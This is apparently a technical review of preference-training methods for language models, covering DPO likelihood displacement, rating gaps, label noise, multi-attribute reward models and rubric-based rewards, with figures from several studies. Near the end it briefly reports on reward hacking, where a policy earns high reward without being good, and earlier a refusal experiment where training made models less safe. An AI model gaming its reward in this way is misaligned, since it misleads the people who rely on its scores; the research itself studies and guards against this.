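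Displacement did serious damage in an experiment that trained models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a refusal counted as better than compliance. If both responses refused or both complied, a reward model picked the better one. Over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. Although the data were meant only to teach refusal, training lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly when the training data contained only pairs of two refusals, which are both good, or only pairs of two compliant responses, which are both bad.

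Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term for the preferred response prevented the fall in refusal rates. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores raised refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but above that refusal rates fell again.

Another remedy, a loss called DPOP, subtracts a penalty when the preferred response falls below its probability under the reference model:

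$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -\log \rho_\theta(y_w))\big]\Big)$$

Suppose the preferred response falls to half its original probability and the rejected one to an eighth. Their log ratios then differ by $\log 4$. With $\lambda = 2$, the penalty is also $\log 4$, so the loss is the same as if neither probability had changed.

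These remedies may be unnecessary for ordinary chat data. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, tried several of them on UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B. Plain DPO had a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 9.4%, compared with 4.5% for DPOP and 4.3% with an added fine-tuning term. Filtering by CHES score gave 8.1% when they kept 90% of the pairs and 6.2% when they kept half. Their filtering kept far more pairs than the 5 to 15% that worked for refusals, and better tuning might have helped the other methods. Still, the results fit Razin and colleagues' view that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following.

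### How large the gap should be

A small rating gap does not mean that the model represents the two responses similarly. Pang and colleagues suspect that close pairs cause displacement because their responses are nearly alike, but when they measured similarity with a separate embedding model, pairs with smaller rating gaps tended to have less similar responses. Close pairs may instead do harm because their labels are less reliable.

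Close pairs are common. Pang and colleagues state that the ratings differ by less than one point in about half of UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs, but by their own counts the gap is below 1 in 18,653 pairs (31%) and below 1.5 in 30,653 (50%). They divided the dataset into three parts by rating gap and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The AlpacaEval win rate rose with the size of the gap. But pairs with large gaps probably also have better preferred responses, since a gap of 4 on a five-point scale requires ratings of 5 and 1. The experiment did not separate the two effects.

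*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that pairs with very large score gaps gave the worst results. The team collected responses from 17 models, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model score them from 0 to 9, and trained with DPO on 30,000 pairs. Pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 gave the best average over several benchmarks. That average was 1.29 points lower with gaps of 1, and 5.42 points lower with gaps of 4 or more. Most of the models' responses averaged between 6 and 7, so a response four points below a good one was probably broken in some obvious way, and the policy would learn little from avoiding it.

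He and colleagues measured how much the scores of five models' responses varied for each prompt. Training on prompts where the scores varied little gave better results on all their benchmarks than training on prompts where they varied a lot. Small differences in quality can therefore be informative if the labels are right.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) varied the quality gap by choosing which models wrote the responses. They used seven sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model and always treated the larger model's response as preferred, which gave 21 datasets. GPT-4o scored a sample of the responses on a scale of 1 to 5. Results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 points and then leveled off. That figure is a dataset average, so many individual pairs had much larger gaps, and in some the smaller model's response was better.

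Pan and colleagues varied the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses, as measured by a reward model, by changing only the rejected ones. Widening the average gap from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the AlpacaEval score by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the score by 0.8. Once the responses differ clearly, making the rejected one worse seems to add little.

A large gap can even be harmful if the preferred responses all come from one source and the rejected ones from another. In one of He and colleagues' tests, an outside model wrote every preferred response, and the policy itself, before training, wrote every rejected one. The trained policy averaged 15.9 on three benchmarks, lower than the 16.9 it scored before training. When both the preferred and the rejected responses included text from both sources, it averaged 29.4. He and colleagues suggest that the policy in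 the first case learned superficial signs of where a response came from, and that DPO suppressed the policy's own way of writing.

### DPO for distant pairs, fine-tuning for close ones

Many developers discard close pairs. Pang and colleagues propose using them differently, with a method called MixDPO. It sorts the pairs by rating gap $g$ and trains first on those with a gap of at least $\tau$, using DPO. It then uses ordinary fine-tuning for the rest, which raises the probability of the preferred response and ignores the rejected one:

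$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixDPO}} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(\Delta_\theta) & \text{if } g \ge \tau \\ -\frac{1}{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) & \text{if } g < \tau \end{cases}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the preferred response. For A and B in the Everest example, fine-tuning would raise A without pushing B down directly. For C and D, it would still teach the policy a wrong answer. With $\tau = 0.5$, 7,387 of UltraFeedback's pairs counted as close, and the results were:

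| Model and method | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before | 3.7% | 10.2% | 3.9% | 4.82 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |
| Mistral-7B, before | 2.4% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 4.53 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 5.1% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 5.14 |
| Mistral-7B, MixDPO | 7.7% | 6.7% | 10.2% | 5.55 |

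On Arena-Hard, MixDPO did worse than DPO with Llama and hardly better with Mistral, although Pang and colleagues describe its improvement as consistent. Part of the gain on AlpacaEval came from sorting and filtering. SelectiveDPO, which trains on pairs from easy to difficult and discards the most difficult, reached 30.4% on the raw score with Llama, but only 8.9% after length correction. Fine-tuning on the close pairs mainly improved the length-corrected score, perhaps because it counteracted DPO's tendency to lengthen responses.

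Llama's length-corrected score fell as the threshold $\tau$ rose, from 14.4% at 0.5 to 6.5% at 1 and 3.8% at 1.5. The last setting sends half of the data to fine-tuning and left the model about where it started. UltraFeedback's preferred responses are poor material for fine-tuning. Llama scored only 0.3% after fine-tuning on all of them without DPO.

It is also unclear whether closeness makes these 7,387 pairs suitable for fine-tuning, since fine-tuning ignores the rejected responses. When Pang and colleagues used DPO on the closest tenth of the pairs and fine-tuning on the next closest tenth, the length-corrected score fell to 8.7%. Either DPO on the closest pairs did harm, or the preferred responses in those pairs were especially useful for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses of distant pairs, while leaving out the closest pairs, would help distinguish these explanations.

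### How good the two responses should be

Three studies tested whether the quality of a pair matters for DPO when the gap stays about the same, and their results appear to conflict:

| Study | Better pairs | Worse pairs | Gap | Gain from better pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Preferred response scores 8 or 9 | Preferred response scores 6 or less | Same mix of gaps in both | 9.35 points, average of benchmarks |
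| Pan and colleagues, large gaps | Average reward −2.98 | Average reward −5.15 | About 3.5 in both | 8.7 points, AlpacaEval |
| Pan and colleagues, small gaps | Average reward −3.56 | Average reward −6.59 | 1.34 and 1.49 | 7.1 points, AlpacaEval |
| Pang and colleagues | Both responses rated high | Both responses rated low | None | −0.2 points (Llama) and 0.9 (Mistral), AlpacaEval |

The rewards are averages for the preferred responses, and all AlpacaEval scores are length-corrected.

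Differences in experimental design explain most of the conflict. In Pang and colleagues' test, both responses in a pair had identical scores, so the label contained no information about which was better, and DPO had no systematic difference between preferred and rejected responses to learn from. The formula Pan and colleagues derived predicts that the policy will then stay near the reference model, whatever the quality of the pairs. The test was also small, with 2,000 pairs, or about 16 training steps at the paper's usual batch size of 128. It shows that quality is of little use without a preference between the responses, which doesn't mean quality is unimportant when there is one.

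Pan and colleagues attribute performance mainly to the quality of the preferred response. They sorted five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into quality levels and paired them in different ways. When the worst response was always rejected, improving the preferred response from the second-lowest level to the best raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best response was always preferred, the score stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever of the others was rejected. Pairing the best response with the second best gave 33.6%, while pairing the second best with the worst gave 30.9%, despite the larger gap in quality.

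When the gap stays the same, better preferred responses come with better rejected ones. The experiments in the table therefore compare good pairs with poor pairs, and do not show that the preferred response alone matters. The effect was also much smaller outside chat. In the large-gap comparison, better pairs raised the score on grade-school mathematics by only 0.7 points.

The combined experiment by He and colleagues is consistent with this. They added one improvement at a time while keeping 14,000 pairs. Selecting moderate gaps raised the average from 42.15 to 42.60, and selecting better responses then raised it to 43.96.

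### Two weak responses can improve a stronger model

Geng and colleagues found that training with DPO on pairs of weak responses can improve a stronger policy, which would not happen if DPO mainly copied the preferred response. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even if it already writes better responses than either.

A simple experiment measured quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. Before training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model produced 5.9 on average:

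| Training | Headings afterward |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning moved the model towards using three headings, but DPO trained it to use more headings, and it kept adding them until nearly every word was a heading. DPO also overshoots when training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes "Yes" more likely. In both cases, training moves the policy along the difference between the two responses and beyond the preferred one. This can help or hurt, depending on which responses lie in that direction. In the Everest example, training could adjust each response separately, so it could not generalize in this way.

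Geng and colleagues then tested the idea on a realistic scale. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that had learned to follow instructions but had not yet had preference training. The original developers had trained it further on responses from much larger models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues instead preferred the responses of a small model to those of an even smaller one. These are averages over 11 benchmarks:

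| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original data with GPT-4o as judge | – | 63.0 |

The smaller model sometimes wrote the better response. GPT-4o agreed with the assumed order in only 80.5% of the Qwen 3B pairs, but replacing the labels with GPT-4o's own did not improve the average.

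The theory behind the result uses a much simpler model, a linear classifier that learns from two teachers. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between a classifier's parameters and the correct ones, so that a higher $\alpha$ means fewer errors. The student has $\alpha_0$, and the better and worse teachers have $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's answers improves it if

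$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, o$$

provided that there are enough dimensions and training stops in time. Here $o$ measures how far the student's errors point in the same direction as the difference between the teachers' errors. Suppose the student has $\alpha_0 = 0.6$ and the teachers 0.3 and 0.1. The student is then right about 70% of the time and the teachers 60% and 53%. The student improves as long as $o$ is below 0.21. For a student with $\alpha_0 = 0.9$, the limit is 0.04. In high dimensions, unrelated errors hardly overlap, so most pairs of teachers meet the condition. Language models that learned from similar text may share more of their errors.

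The pairs in these results are weaker than the policy but not necessarily bad. GPT-4o rated the preferred responses from Qwen 3B 3.98 out of 5 on average. The much weaker responses from Qwen 1.5B helped less. Geng and colleagues found that raising the quality of the preferred responses improved the results until that quality reached about the policy's own level, and made little difference beyond it.

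That finding also helps reconcile their work with that of He and colleagues, who started from the same Tülu model. The model's own responses averaged 6.69 on their scale, so their low-scoring pairs, with preferred responses at 6 or less, were below its usual level, and their high-scoring pairs were above it. A pair's absolute quality may matter less than how it compares with what the model already writes.

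Pairs can also do harm when both responses are far better than the policy's own. Only two of the 21 Qwen datasets made Tülu worse. In those two, the preferred responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model. The probabilities of both responses fell during training, although both were good and the policy should have moved towards them. Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO taught the policy to avoid good behavior.

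### How many wrong labels training can tolerate

Annotators make more mistakes on close pairs, even if those pairs are worth learning from. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyzes how labeling errors affect DPO and related losses during a limited number of training steps. In its setup, each prompt is a statement, and the correct response is one of two words, depending on whether the policy should agree. The statements form two clusters in the policy's hidden space. The separation between these clusters therefore reflects how easily the policy can distinguish the two kinds of statement, not how different two responses are.

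If the clusters are tight and far apart and there is enough data, the error on new statements stays close to zero until nearly half of the labels are wrong. If they are not, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2 (1 - 2\varepsilon)^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong labels and $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are. Wrong labels in a quarter of the data multiply the number by 4, and wrong labels in 40% multiply it by 25. Halving $\gamma$ also multiplies it by 4.

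Im and Li tested this by flipping labels in Anthropic's collection of statements about a model's behavior. Llama-3.1-8B's hidden vectors for statements about willingness to make acausal trades formed two well-separated clusters, whose averages were 18.3 apart. For statements about wanting to remove safety precautions, the distance was 5.1. Accuracy held up under more label noise on the first topic than on the second. The instruction-tuned version of the same model separated the statements better on both topics and tolerated more noise, while a smaller model did worse at both. A dataset with clear preferences can therefore still be hard for a particular model to learn from.

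### Filtering, weighting or changing the loss

Im and Li's formula gives a rough way to compare filtering with weighting. If $N$ examples have a share $\varepsilon$ of wrong labels, they are worth about $N(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ examples without errors. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 distant pairs with 5% wrong labels and 5,000 close pairs with more. Assume that both kinds teach the same thing, and that a developer can weight each pair by $1-2\varepsilon$. The dataset is then worth this many error-free pairs:

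| Wrong labels among close pairs | Keep all pairs equally | Discard close pairs | Weight pairs by reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4,900 | 4,050 | 5,300 |
| 40% | 3,025 | 4,050 | 4,250 |

Discarding close pairs helps only if more than about 31% of their labels are wrong. Weighting pairs by label reliability is better than either discarding close pairs or keeping them at full weight, but it requires an estimate of how reliable each label is. With that estimate, the soft-label loss applies such a weighting at the start of training, when its gradient is proportional to $1-2\varepsilon$. Losses that take the rating gap as an input also give close pairs less influence, and tie models can treat the two items in a pair as equal.

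Weighting does not solve every problem, because the calculation counts only wrong labels. In the refusal experiment, a pair of refusals could make the policy less safe even if its label was correct. For such pairs, it makes more sense to filter by how similarly the model represents the two responses, or to add a loss term that keeps the preferred one likely. If both responses are bad, adding this term is a mistake unless the preferred one is at least as good as what the policy already writes.

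Developers can also widen the gap between two close responses by changing the prompt. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this for prompts with several constraints, such as a word limit. Two responses can get the same total score by each satisfying three of six constraints, even when each satisfies the three that the other breaks. The method picks one response and reverses every constraint it breaks, so that "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words". In this example, that response now satisfies all six constraints and the other satisfies none, so the gap grows from zero to six.

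The method's loss also includes a margin that grows with the number of constraints on which the responses differ. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method scored 67.1% on SysBench, a test of following instructions over several turns, while DPO scored 62.5%. On Multi-IF, the scores were 69.2% and 66.7%. The reversal only works for constraints that have a clear opposite. Nobody can rewrite the Everest question to make A perfect and B wrong, because both answer it correctly.

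## Scoring several attributes separately

Two responses can have nearly the same overall rating because one is more accurate and the other is easier to follow. Separate scores for accuracy and clarity record this difference, which a pairwise choice or a single rating doesn't. Such scores are worth collecting only if annotators can judge each attribute independently of the others.

### Five scores from one network

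The five attributes that NVIDIA uses come from *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset of 37,000 responses. Wang and colleagues kept them for *HelpSteer2*:

- Helpfulness: how useful the response is overall.
- Correctness: whether it includes the relevant facts, without errors.
- Coherence: whether it is clear and consistent.
- Complexity: how much expertise it takes to write.
- Verbosity: how much detail it gives, relative to what the prompt asks for.

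A reward model needs only a small change to predict all five. The network turns the prompt and the response into a long list of numbers, $h(x,y)$. An ordinary reward model has one output head, which multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results. Wang and colleagues use five heads, one for each attribute, and train them and the network on the squared error:

$$\hat s_k = w_k^\top h(x,y), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} (\hat s_k - s_k)^2$$

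If the recorded scores are 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2, and the model predicts 3.5, 4, 3.8, 1.5 and 2.2, the loss is $0.25 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.58$. The sum weights every attribute equally, but helpfulness and correctness vary most across responses. If a model always predicted each attribute's average, more than two thirds of its squared error would come from those two, so they dominate early training.

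Longer responses are often better, so a model that learns only from choices may start to reward length itself. Wang and colleagues expect the verbosity head to correct this common fault, because a model that has to predict verbosity separately can learn to distinguish length from quality.

Separate scores also let developers ask a policy for a particular kind of response. In SteerLM, the reward model scores existing responses on five attributes, and the policy learns to write each response given the prompt and those scores. At test time, Wang and colleagues asked for scores of 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but only 2 on complexity and verbosity. An improved version of the method raised the model's MT-Bench score from 7.96 to 8.28, compared with 8.04 after DPO, but the team had also used MT-Bench to choose which saved version of the model to test. The model's scores on AlpacaEval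 and Arena-Hard did not improve.

### Whether annotators judge the attributes separately

Correlation measures how closely two scores rise and fall together:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s_1, s_2)}{\mathrm{sd}(s_1)\,\mathrm{sd}(s_2)}$$

The correlation between two scores is 1 if one is an exact rising linear function of the other, 0 if there is no linear relation, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The table shows each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer2. Agreement is the weighted kappa between annotators. The last column estimates how often the more helpful of two responses gets the lower score on the attribute. The estimate is $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, which assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and that the correlation $\rho$ is the same within pairs as across all responses.

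| Attribute | Average score | Agreement | Correlation with helpfulness | Opposite order (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 0.79 | 1 | – |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 11% |
| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 44% |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 48% |

Real scores come in whole steps, so many of these opposite orders would be ties. Even so, the estimates suggest that helpfulness and correctness rarely conflict, while verbosity is almost unrelated to helpfulness. Coherence has a low correlation partly because most responses score near the maximum, which leaves little variation.

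A correlation of 0.94 can have two causes. The attributes may really go together, since a wrong answer is seldom helpful. Or annotators may show a halo effect, in which their overall impression of a response affects every score. Someone who likes a response may rate it as more correct without checking the facts.

The agreement figures give a rough test for shared errors. If single annotators' scores correlate at 0.79, the average of three annotators has a reliability of $3(0.79)/(1 + 2(0.79)) = 0.92$. If helpfulness and correctness were the same quality, and annotators made unrelated errors in scoring them, the two averages would correlate at about 0.92. The measured correlation is slightly higher, so annotators' errors on the two attributes are probably correlated. A halo effect could cause this, but so could annotators overlooking a factual mistake and rating both attributes too high. Giving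 each attribute to different annotators would remove both problems, but for HelpSteer2 the same person scored all five.

If two attributes are nearly the same in the data, predicting both should add little. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained one 70-billion-parameter model on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone. The first scored 92.4 on RewardBench and the second 93.0, a difference about as large as the sampling error. The single-attribute model was also easier to use, because it didn't require deciding how to weigh five scores. But RewardBench tests only whether a model can tell which response is better overall, so it doesn't measure whether the model can show that a response is accurate but too long, which is the purpose of predicting the other attributes.

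### ArmoRM and its gate

The best-known multi-attribute model of 2024 was ArmoRM. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built it in two stages in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model and froze its network, so that training could no longer change $h(x,y)$. They then fitted 19 linear heads on top of the network to ratings from eight datasets. Because the network was frozen, this was ordinary linear regression, which they ran on a CPU.

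The second stage turns the 19 scores into one reward. A small network called the gate reads the prompt and produces a weight $g_k(x)$ for each attribute. The weights are never negative and add up to one. The reward is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\,\big(\hat s_k - \lambda_k\, \hat s_{\text{verbosity}}\big)$$

The gate learns from preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, while everything else stays frozen. Suppose a response scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety. On a dangerous request, the gate might weight helpfulness at 0.2 and safety at 0.8, which gives a reward of 0.24. On a math problem, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.73. Because the gate takes only the prompt as input, it applies the same weights to every response to that prompt.

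The term with $\lambda_k$ corrects for length. Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so any mixture of them with nonnegative weights would also favor long responses. Wang and colleagues subtracted just enough of the verbosity score from each attribute to bring its correlation with verbosity to zero on UltraFeedback. This assumes that the whole correlation is bias. If longer answers to some prompts are better because they contain more of what the user needs, the correction penalizes them too. There would be little to correct in HelpSteer2, where verbosity and helpfulness are almost uncorrelated.

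ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench (including some older test sets), compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its network. The improvement may come from additional data rather than from the attributes, because the heads and the gate learned from large datasets of further ratings and comparisons. A single new head trained on the same data would have been a useful control. Dorka's quantile model uses the same kind of gate.

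*reward-lens* (2026) looked for traces of the attributes inside the network. It measured how many layers a model needs before the score difference between two responses reaches half its final size. A single-reward model from Skywork needed about 90% of its layers for every kind of pair. ArmoRM needed fewer on average, the number varied more from pair to pair, and differences in correctness appeared earliest. The paper attributes this to the multi-attribute design. But the design may not be the cause, because ArmoRM's frozen network had learned only from ordinary comparisons and the two models had different training data.

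### Training on comparisons and attributes together

Comparisons are plentiful but record only an overall verdict, while good attribute ratings are detailed but scarce. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, one network learns from both. It has a comparison head $w_S$ and a set of attribute heads $W_M$, and training minimizes the sum of their losses:

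$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(w_S^\top [h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)]\big) + \big\lVert W_M^\top h(x',y') - s \big\rVert^2$$

The comparisons and the ratings can come from different prompts. After training, developers can use the comparison head alone, the average of the attribute heads, or both.

Zhang and colleagues give two arguments for sharing the network. The first is statistical. Both losses contain information about the same network parameters, so using both should give more precise estimates of these parameters and make both kinds of head more accurate. The proof assumes that the overall preference and the attributes are positively correlated, but this seems unnecessary. The terms that represent the extra information are squared, so an attribute that falls as overall quality rises is as informative as one that rises. The proof does need a single network that can represent the overall reward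 and all the attributes correctly.

The second argument does depend on positive correlation. Let $r$ be the comparison head's reward and $m$ the average of the attribute scores. The theorem states that

$$m(x,y) \ge c\, r(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

with the same constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$ for every response. If $c$ is positive, a high overall reward guarantees a certain average attribute score. The constant $c$ is positive if the preferred responses in the comparison data have a higher total of predicted attribute scores than the rejected ones, averaged over all pairs.

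Trade-off pairs can satisfy this assumption. Suppose the attributes are depth and brevity, and the preferred response typically scores 7 points higher on depth and 1 point lower on brevity. The total rises by 6, so the assumption holds and the average score guaranteed by the theorem rises with the overall reward, even though brevity falls. If the preferred response typically gains 1 point of depth and loses 4 of brevity, the total falls by 3. The assumption fails, and the guaranteed average no longer rises with the overall reward. The heads can still learn from such data, since one head can give a feature a positive weight and another a negative weight. But developers can no longer take a high overall reward as a sign of high attribute scores.

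Even when the assumption holds, the theorem only guarantees a minimum attribute average for each response, so a response with a higher overall reward can still have a lower average. With $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, responses with overall rewards of 4 and 3 have minimum averages of 1 and 0.5, but their actual averages could be 1.2 and 2. The proof's value for $\varepsilon$ can also be so large that the minimum is too low to be informative.

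The experiments compared joint training with training each kind of head alone. These are the RewardBench scores:

| Model and data (comparisons, ratings) | Attribute heads alone | Attribute heads, joint | Comparison head alone | Comparison head, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B (40,000, HelpSteer2) | 55.8 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Mistral 7B (40,000, HelpSteer2) | 66.0 | 79.9 | 68.5 | 77.8 |
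| Gemma 2B (400,000, UltraFeedback) | 50.6 | 63.6 | 68.2 | 72.8 |
| Mistral 7B (400,000, UltraFeedback) | 76.3 | 80.7 | 76.3 | 79.8 |

Joint training improved both the comparison head and the attribute heads in every row, and the attribute heads usually gained more. But the joint models also had more training data, since each of the other models used only one of the two datasets. A smaller experiment avoids this problem by deriving the comparisons from UltraFeedback's own ratings. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, joint training raised the comparison head's score from 52.9 to 56.4 and the attribute heads' score from 50.0 to 56.3. This suggests that combining the two losses improves both kinds of head even without new data, although all these scores are close to 50, the score expected from guessing.

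Zhang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model that matched ArmoRM's score of 90.4 with 20,000 attribute-rated responses instead of 585,400. The comparisons it trained on came from Skywork's dataset, and Skywork's own single-reward model of the same size scored 93.1. Good comparisons may therefore matter more than attributes for choosing the better response overall.

The team did not test trade-off pairs directly. The closest case is the hard part of RM-Bench, where the correct response is concise and the wrong one is elaborate. A plain average of HelpSteer2's attributes counts complexity and verbosity as merits, so it can favor the wrong response. Joint training helped the helpfulness head least on these pairs, where style and correctness conflict. The correct response's average advantage in helpfulness rose only from 0.26 to 0.28 in normalized units, compared with a rise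 from 0.08 to 0.43 on pairs written in the same style.

Joint training also led the verbosity head to score concise responses higher than elaborate ones, by an average of 0.33 on the hard pairs and 0.30 on the easy ones. The complexity head still scored the elaborate responses higher. Unless the published figures reverse the sign for verbosity, the verbosity head had stopped measuring verbosity, even though RewardBench scores had improved.

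Attributes may be more useful for preventing reward hacking, in which a policy finds responses that earn high rewards without being good. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with no KL penalty, which makes hacking easier. GPT-4o preferred the policy trained on the joint model's comparison head to one trained on an ordinary Bradley-Terry model in 76% of comparisons with the smaller dataset and 71% with the larger one. With the ordinary model, complexity and verbosity rose, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. With the joint model, all five rose, but its own attribute heads produced the scores for both policies, so they are not an independent check.

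### Yes-or-no judgments from written comments

A fixed list of attributes leaves out whatever matters only for some prompts, such as whether code contains comments. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, let annotators' own remarks determine the criteria. Their method, binary flexible feedback, uses NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, in which up to three people wrote a paragraph about each response. It has five steps:

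1. A language model reads each comment and lists the principles it mentions, such as "accuracy of information" or "code readability".
2. For each principle, it quotes the supporting passage and records whether the response satisfies the principle: yes, no or partially. The team discards a principle if the quoted passage does not match the comment.
3. The team discards every "partially", which accounts for 13.8% of the judgments. It also discards judgments of overall helpfulness.
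4. It keeps a principle only if every other annotator of that response mentioned a similar one.
5. A reward model learns to answer yes or no, given a prompt, a response and a principle. The reward is $\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$.

The reward is 2.2 if the model gives "yes" a probability of 90%, and zero if the probability is 50%. Unlike a Bradley-Terry reward, this number is meaningful for a single response. Developers can also name a new principle when they use the model, without retraining it.

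Wang and colleagues drop "partially" because they can't tell from a comment whether it means 10% or 90%. They think two levels are easier to apply consistently than five, since annotators may disagree about where "concise" becomes "very concise". But dropping "partially" removes the middling cases, as filtering does for plain good and bad labels. Suppose an annotator writes that response B in the Everest example gives the right temperature but only partly explains it. The record would keep "accuracy: yes" and lose the judgment about the explanation, which is the only way B is worse than A.

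The fourth step was the strictest filter, and only about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million principles remained at the end, an average of 1.27 per comment. Three volunteers then checked 126 of the results, and the majority agreed with the extracted judgment in 88.9% of cases. The final data are therefore fairly faithful to the comments, but they mostly cover points obvious enough for several people to mention.

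The table compares reward models with 70 billion parameters. JudgeBench, like RM-Bench, mainly tests whether a model can recognize correct answers.

| Training | Principle at test time | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | RM-Bench, overall | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, Bradley-Terry | – | 89.2 | 64.2 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes/no on helpfulness only | Helpfulness | 85.3 | 72.2 | 79.9 | 71.4 |
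| Yes/no on many principles | Always accuracy | 85.3 | 79.6 | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Yes/no on many principles | Chosen for each category | 85.5 | 80.5 | 83.6 | 76.3 |

On RM-Bench, the gain over Bradley-Terry comes entirely from the harder comparisons. When the correct response is also the more elaborate one, Bradley-Terry does better, which suggests it partly rewards style. On JudgeBench, most of the gain depends on choosing a suitable principle for each category of questions. Being able to choose the principle is an advantage for developers who know what they want to measure, but it gives the model information about the test that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't have.

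The team also built PrincipleBench, a test of 487 items about qualities such as clarity and lack of repetition. On this test, the lead over Bradley-Terry was small, at 91.6 against 89.5. Each item pairs a response that satisfies a principle with one that does not, and all three annotators had to agree on both, so the test contains only pairs that clearly differ on the attribute.

A policy trained with binary flexible feedback improved from 44.0% to 55.6% on a newer version of Arena-Hard, while one trained with the Bradley-Terry model reached 47.5%. The gap may not come from the training method alone, because the first policy's reward model, unlike the Bradley-Terry model, also reasoned step by step before each judgment.

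How developers use written comments seems to matter. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained a model to write an annotator's justification before naming the better response. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a model trained only to name the better response scored 90.0. Turning comments into judgments on named principles may work better because each judgment is then tied to a specific quality.

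### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric goes one step further and fixes the criteria for a prompt before anyone grades a response. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually with a reference answer to work from. A second model, the judge, checks each response against them. If $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it does not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

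$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, which describe errors to avoid, got 0.9. If there is only one criterion and a program can check it, such as a correct final answer, the reward is the same as the one usually used for training on mathematics and code.

Here is a possible rubric for the Everest question. Response E is a copy of A with the temperature changed to 50 °C.

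| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a temperature of about 70 °C | 1.0 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Says that water boils when its vapour pressure equals the air pressure | 0.7 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Says roughly how low the air pressure is | 0.3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Avoids claiming that the boiling point is the same everywhere | 0.9 | yes | yes | no | yes |
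| Reward | 2.9 in total | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.66 |

The rubric puts A above B and B above C, and shows why. But E gets the same reward as B, even though E gives the wrong temperature and B is correct, because E's explanation makes up for its answer. An empty response would get 0.31 for avoiding the pitfall.

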